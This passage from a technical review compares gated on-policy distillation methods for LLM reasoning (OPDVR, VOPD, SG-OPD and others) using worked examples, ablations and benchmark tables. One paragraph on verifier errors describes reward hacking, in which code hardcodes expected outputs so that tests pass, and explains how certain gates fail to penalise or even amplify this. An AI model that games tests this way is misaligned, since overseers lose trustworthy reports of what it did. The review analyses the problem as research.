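| VOPD | +0.79 | −0.33 | +0.79 | −0.33 |

Only OPDVR removes both conflicts and keeps both agreements. The weighted sum reverses the conflicting tokens, which none of the gates does.

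### Credit and blame for every token

Gates that compare the teacher with a rollout's outcome rely on the assumption that the outcome is evidence about each token in the rollout. This is not literally true. A sound first step can lead to a wrong answer because of a slip 2,000 tokens later, and a lucky guess can produce a correct answer despite a bad argument. The assumption may still be useful on average, and for OPDVR the average is easy to work out.

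Let $P$ be the student's success rate after writing a given token. The token then appears in a correct rollout with probability $P$, so its average gated score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R_t] = \begin{cases} P\,R_t & \text{if the teacher favours the token}\\ (1-P)\,R_t & \text{if the teacher disfavours it}\end{cases}$$

Lin and colleagues use this expression in their proof. It shows that, on average, the gate shrinks the teacher's score but never changes its sign. The score shrinks less when the success rate supports the teacher.

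In the earlier example, where the student succeeds 60% of the time after either "so" or "therefore", OPD changed the two logits by +0.55 and −0.55. With the gate, the average scores are 0.6 × 0.59 = +0.35 and 0.4 × (−1.61) = −0.64, and the logits change by +0.25 and −0.25. The student still copies the teacher's style, at a little under half the speed, so a gate does little to stop it from picking up habits that an outcome check can't detect.

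Sound steps in failed attempts lose more of the teacher's reward. Suppose the student solves a hard problem 10% of the time after a good opening and 2% of the time after a poor one. The teacher scores the good opening +0.69 and the poor one −0.29, a gap of 0.98 under OPD. Under OPDVR, the good opening averages only +0.07 and the poor one −0.28, which reduces the gap to 0.35. The gate therefore withholds most of the teacher's positive reward on hard problems, where the student learns least from outcome rewards alone.

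Reducing the use of teacher scores on wrong rollouts may discard useful guidance. Armandpour and colleagues found that the scores pointed in a useful direction more often on wrong rollouts than on correct ones. *SG-OPD* acknowledges that its gate may suppress useful intermediate steps when the final answer is wrong. In its case study, the strongest conflicts clustered at turning points in the reasoning of a wrong solution, where good advice would matter most.

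*DiffGate* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives selected failed rollouts extra guidance from the teacher. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) cites another method that distils only on prompts where every rollout fails. The two opposing approaches seem unlikely to both be right for the same teacher. DiffGate probably works better when the teacher is strong and can still judge the student's prefixes, and OPDVR when the teacher endorses plausible mistakes.

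In correct rollouts, the gate protects unusual but valid solutions. If the student's habit of listing every case works 80% of the time and the teacher scores it at −0.69, OPDVR reduces the average penalty to −0.14. But an invalid step that leads to the right answer 80% of the time gets the same protection. Lin and colleagues regard the student's confidence in a Type I token as consistent with the correct outcome. When the answer is a lucky guess, however, that confidence is misplaced, and the teacher's low score was the only correction.

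### What the theory and the reversed gate show

Lin and colleagues prove that a single gated update cannot lower the success rate, and that with a modest step size it also cannot move the student away from the teacher. The proof assumes that the teacher log-ratio at each prefix increases linearly with the success rate $P$. Under this assumption, plain OPD also favours the tokens that lead to success, so the theorem doesn't explain why gating should be better. The near-zero cosines at single tokens also give reason to doubt the assumption.

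A second argument is that a student could end up better than its teacher. Suppose one token decides the answer, and the student picks the right one 40% of the time and the teacher 30%. OPD would lower the student to 30%. With OPDVR, the right token is Type I and the wrong one is Type II, so the gate removes both scores and the student stays at 40%. The gate preserves the student's advantage but cannot increase it, whereas an outcome reward would have raised the student above 40%.

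Nor can a gate correct an error that both models make equally often, because the log-ratio is then zero.

The best experimental evidence for token-level gating is an ablation in which Lin and colleagues reversed the gate, keeping only the tokens that OPDVR drops. With the reversed gate, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 44.6, compared with 49.1 for OPDVR, 47.8 for OPD and 42.0 before training, and it scored below OPD on all six benchmarks. Since both gates pass about half of the tokens, the 4.5-point difference between them must come from which tokens they pass, so the outcome carries information about when to follow the teacher. The reversed gate still improved the student, as the calculation for "so" and "therefore" would suggest, because either half of the teacher's scores pulls the student toward the teacher.

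### When every rollout has the same outcome

When all the responses in a group have the same outcome, GRPO gets no signal from the outcome reward. This was true of about two thirds of the groups in Shi and colleagues' runs, so a gate that uses outcomes to decide when to trust the teacher needs a separate rule for these groups.

OPDVR uses each rollout's own result, so it works as usual, even with one rollout per prompt. Lin and colleagues also tested a variant that uses the sign of the GRPO advantage instead. Its formula gives no update when the advantage is zero, so the variant discards both the teacher's scores and the outcome signal for these groups. It still averaged 49.4 with groups of eight, compared with 48.4 for OPD and 44.8 for GRPO.

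When the advantage is zero, SG-OPD with $\beta = 1$ reverts to plain OPD, because a zero advantage never agrees with the teacher in sign. According to Gan and colleagues, Uni-OPD also reverts to plain OPD, so it cannot detect a misleading teacher on a prompt where every rollout fails.

RG-OPD's formula treats an advantage of zero as negative. When every rollout in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the gate keeps the rollouts to which the teacher assigns lower probability than the student does, and trains the student toward the teacher on them. This is the first of the two failures that RG-OPD is meant to prevent, and it should become more common as the student improves. Using the raw outcome instead when the advantage is zero would fix it.

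VOPD cannot compute a correlation when every rollout in a group has the same outcome, so it uses a fixed $w$ of 1.25 for these groups, as ExOPD does. This makes it identical to ExOPD on about two thirds of its groups. It also extrapolates past the teacher when every rollout has failed, even though the verifier's results don't support this.

### How noisy the correlation is

In the remaining groups, VOPD estimates $c$ from very few rollouts. If the teacher's scores were unrelated to correctness, $c$ would still have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for groups of four and 0.38 for groups of eight. Two of the six ways to assign two successes and two failures to the four scores in the example give a $c$ of 0.53 or more, so a value that high would occur by chance a third of the time.

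Shi and colleagues found a positive average $c$ throughout training, with both VOPD and plain OPD. That average covers many groups, so it is decent evidence that the teacher's ranking contains some information about correctness. They also found that $c$ varied widely between prompts, and suggest that VOPD gains by identifying the prompts where the teacher is wrong. But noise alone would produce wide variation in groups of four, even if the teacher were equally reliable on every prompt.

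Length may account for part of the correlation. Early in training, the implicit teacher reward is negative on average, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Responses cut off at the length limit are long and count as failures, which makes $c$ positive even if the teacher does not score mistakes lower. But as the student approaches the teacher, the average token reward should turn positive, which should reverse this effect. The average $c$ stayed positive, so length probably does not explain the whole correlation.

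Doubling the group size from four to eight hardly changed the results. The smaller student scored 57.1 instead of 57.3 on AIME 2024 and 43.5 instead of 42.7 on AIME 2025. Either VOPD is robust to the noise, which is plausible because $w$ only ranges from 0.75 to 1.25, or the prompt-by-prompt adjustment matters less than the average amount of extrapolation. Running VOPD with the values of $c$ shuffled between prompts would distinguish these explanations.

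Changing $\lambda$ gives a partial check. With $\lambda = -0.25$, so that agreement with the verifier weakens the teacher's influence, the larger student scored 70.0 and 65.4 on the two AIME sets, about the same as plain OPD (69.6 and 65.8). With a positive $\lambda$, so that agreement strengthens the teacher's influence, it scored 73.3 and 68.1.

### When the verifier is wrong

A gate needs correct verdicts, but a wrong verdict usually does less damage than it does in GRPO. Suppose the correct rollout from the first example is one of two correct ones in a group of four, and the verifier marks it wrong. Under GRPO, the advantage of every token in that rollout falls from +1 to −0.58. Under OPDVR, the error can change a token's value by no more than the size of the teacher's score for it, so the favoured token drops from +0.69 to 0 and the disfavoured one from 0 to −0.29.

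The reversed gate in Lin and colleagues' ablation is the same as OPDVR with a verifier that is always wrong. If performance fell linearly from the normal OPDVR result to the reversed-gate result as more verdicts were wrong, OPDVR would lose its lead over OPD once 29% of verdicts were wrong. The real relationship may not be linear, and errors that always affect the same kind of answer could do more harm than random ones.

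Wrongly accepted answers are a bigger problem. If a program hardcodes the expected outputs and the teacher scores the relevant tokens at −2, OPD discourages the hardcoding. OPDVR drops the penalty because the tests passed, while SG-OPD with $\beta = 1$ keeps it. If the teacher has learned the same exploit, its signal agrees with the test results, and a gate based on agreement fails to block the exploit or even amplifies it.

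A single wrong outcome can change VOPD's correlation $c$ a lot. In the group of four, changing one outcome moves $c$ from 0.53 to as low as −0.31 or as high as 0.93. At the default $\lambda$, though, $w$ starts at 1.13 and stays between 0.92 and 1.23.

### Testing the teacher's own answers

The student's outcome is indirect evidence about the teacher. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) tests the teacher directly. The teacher writes its own answers to a prompt, and the verifier scores them. If the teacher scores well enough, the student trains on that prompt with ordinary OPD. Otherwise, it trains with GRPO. In the first example, the four tokens get the values in the OPD row of the table if the teacher passes. If it fails, they get +1 in the correct rollout and −1 in the wrong one.

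This beat plain OPD in all six single-subject settings, which used students with 4 and 35 billion parameters. When training covered several subjects together, the average over seven benchmarks rose by 1.14 and 0.95 points. The extra answers mostly used teacher hardware that would otherwise have been idle, and in one 35-billion-parameter run they lengthened each step by 5.9%.

The test works whether or not the student's outcomes vary, but it has two gaps. A teacher that can solve a problem from the start may still misjudge the student's half-finished attempt, as the earlier evidence on unfamiliar prefixes suggests. And when the teacher and all the student's rollouts fail, GRPO provides no signal to replace the teacher's.

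Xu and Zhang check each requirement of an answer separately, so they rely less on the assumption that a whole rollout is good or bad. They use scientific questions whose answer keys are divided into requirements, such as a correct calculation or a correct mechanism. Four expert teachers cover four kinds of requirement. When a student's rollout fails a requirement, the student gets distillation for it from the matching expert only if the expert's own answer satisfies that requirement.

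An expert that passes the check affects only the tokens to which it gives the lowest probabilities, roughly a tenth of the response, and their immediate neighbours. Its score is always a penalty, which Xu and Zhang add to the GRPO advantage. Because the selection uses only the expert's probabilities and ignores the student's, the expert can penalise a token even when it gives that token a higher probability than the student does.

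These are the group averages for a 4-billion-parameter student. All but the first row add distillation to GRPO.

| Training | Scientific reasoning | Chemistry and medicine | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 53.0 | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| One expert per prompt, all tokens | 50.1 | 56.4 | 73.2 |
| Full method | 55.0 | 59.3 | 74.0 |
| Full method without the gate | 50.6 | 57.7 | 73.5 |
| Full method with random tokens | 48.7 | 47.2 | 68.4 |

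This is some of the clearest evidence that a gate can make a failing combination of the two rewards work. Ungated distillation made scientific reasoning worse than GRPO alone did, while gated distillation made it better. But choosing which tokens to penalise mattered even more than choosing the teacher. When the same number of tokens were penalised at random, the student lost up to 12 points, perhaps because penalising arbitrary tokens damages text that was fine. The method also needs a detailed answer key and a checker for each requirement, which most training problems lack.

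### Comparing the gates

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the models have similar names. Plain OPD from a GRPO-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to a student of the same size averaged 47.8 in Lin and colleagues' experiments and 64.7 in Shi and colleagues', but the teachers, benchmarks and length limits all differed. Gains over OPD within the same experiment are a fairer measure, although they still depend on how much room for improvement the teacher leaves. This comparison leaves out RG-OPD because its models and benchmarks overlap too little with the others'.

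| Gain over OPD, in points | Lin, 4B | Lin, 1.7B | SG-OPD paper, 1.7B | Shi, 4B | Shi, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPD plus GRPO | −0.1 | −0.4 | not run | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| ExOPD, no verifier | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| RLSD | −3.0 | +0.7 | not run | not run | not run |
| SG-OPD | −0.3 | +0.6 | +2.0 | not run | not run |
| OPDVR | +1.3 | +1.9 | not run | not run | not run |
| VOPD | not run | not run | not run | +1.7 | +2.4 |

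Each gate does best in the experiments of the group that proposed it. Among the papers covered here, SG-OPD is the only one of the three that another group has rerun, and most of its gain disappeared. That rerun, by Lin and colleagues, may have been incomplete, because they mention only the settings for the gate. The original method also trains the student on the teacher's correct solutions early on, which alone accounted for about one point.

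The original result was also fragile. It came from a single training run chosen from more than 50, and the same run had scored 1.2 points lower ten steps earlier. At $w = 1.8$, ExOPD fell to 24.7 while the gate alone reached 28.8. This difference is large enough to suggest that gating at least makes strong extrapolation safer.

No other group appears to have rerun OPDVR or VOPD yet. Shi and colleagues discuss OPDVR but did not include it among their baselines. Gan and colleagues had earlier gained 5.2 points by dropping conflicting rollouts. Their test is nearly the same as RG-OPD's, so their result gives RG-OPD some independent support.

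The gains also depend heavily on small competition benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter student, about 90% of VOPD's total gain over OPD came from four sets of 30 problems each. On the three largest benchmarks, with 272 to 674 problems each, that student gained 0.5 to 0.6 points. The smaller student gained 1.2 to 1.8 points on those three, which is more convincing, but ExOPD, which ignores the verifier, already achieved about 60% of that student's average gain.
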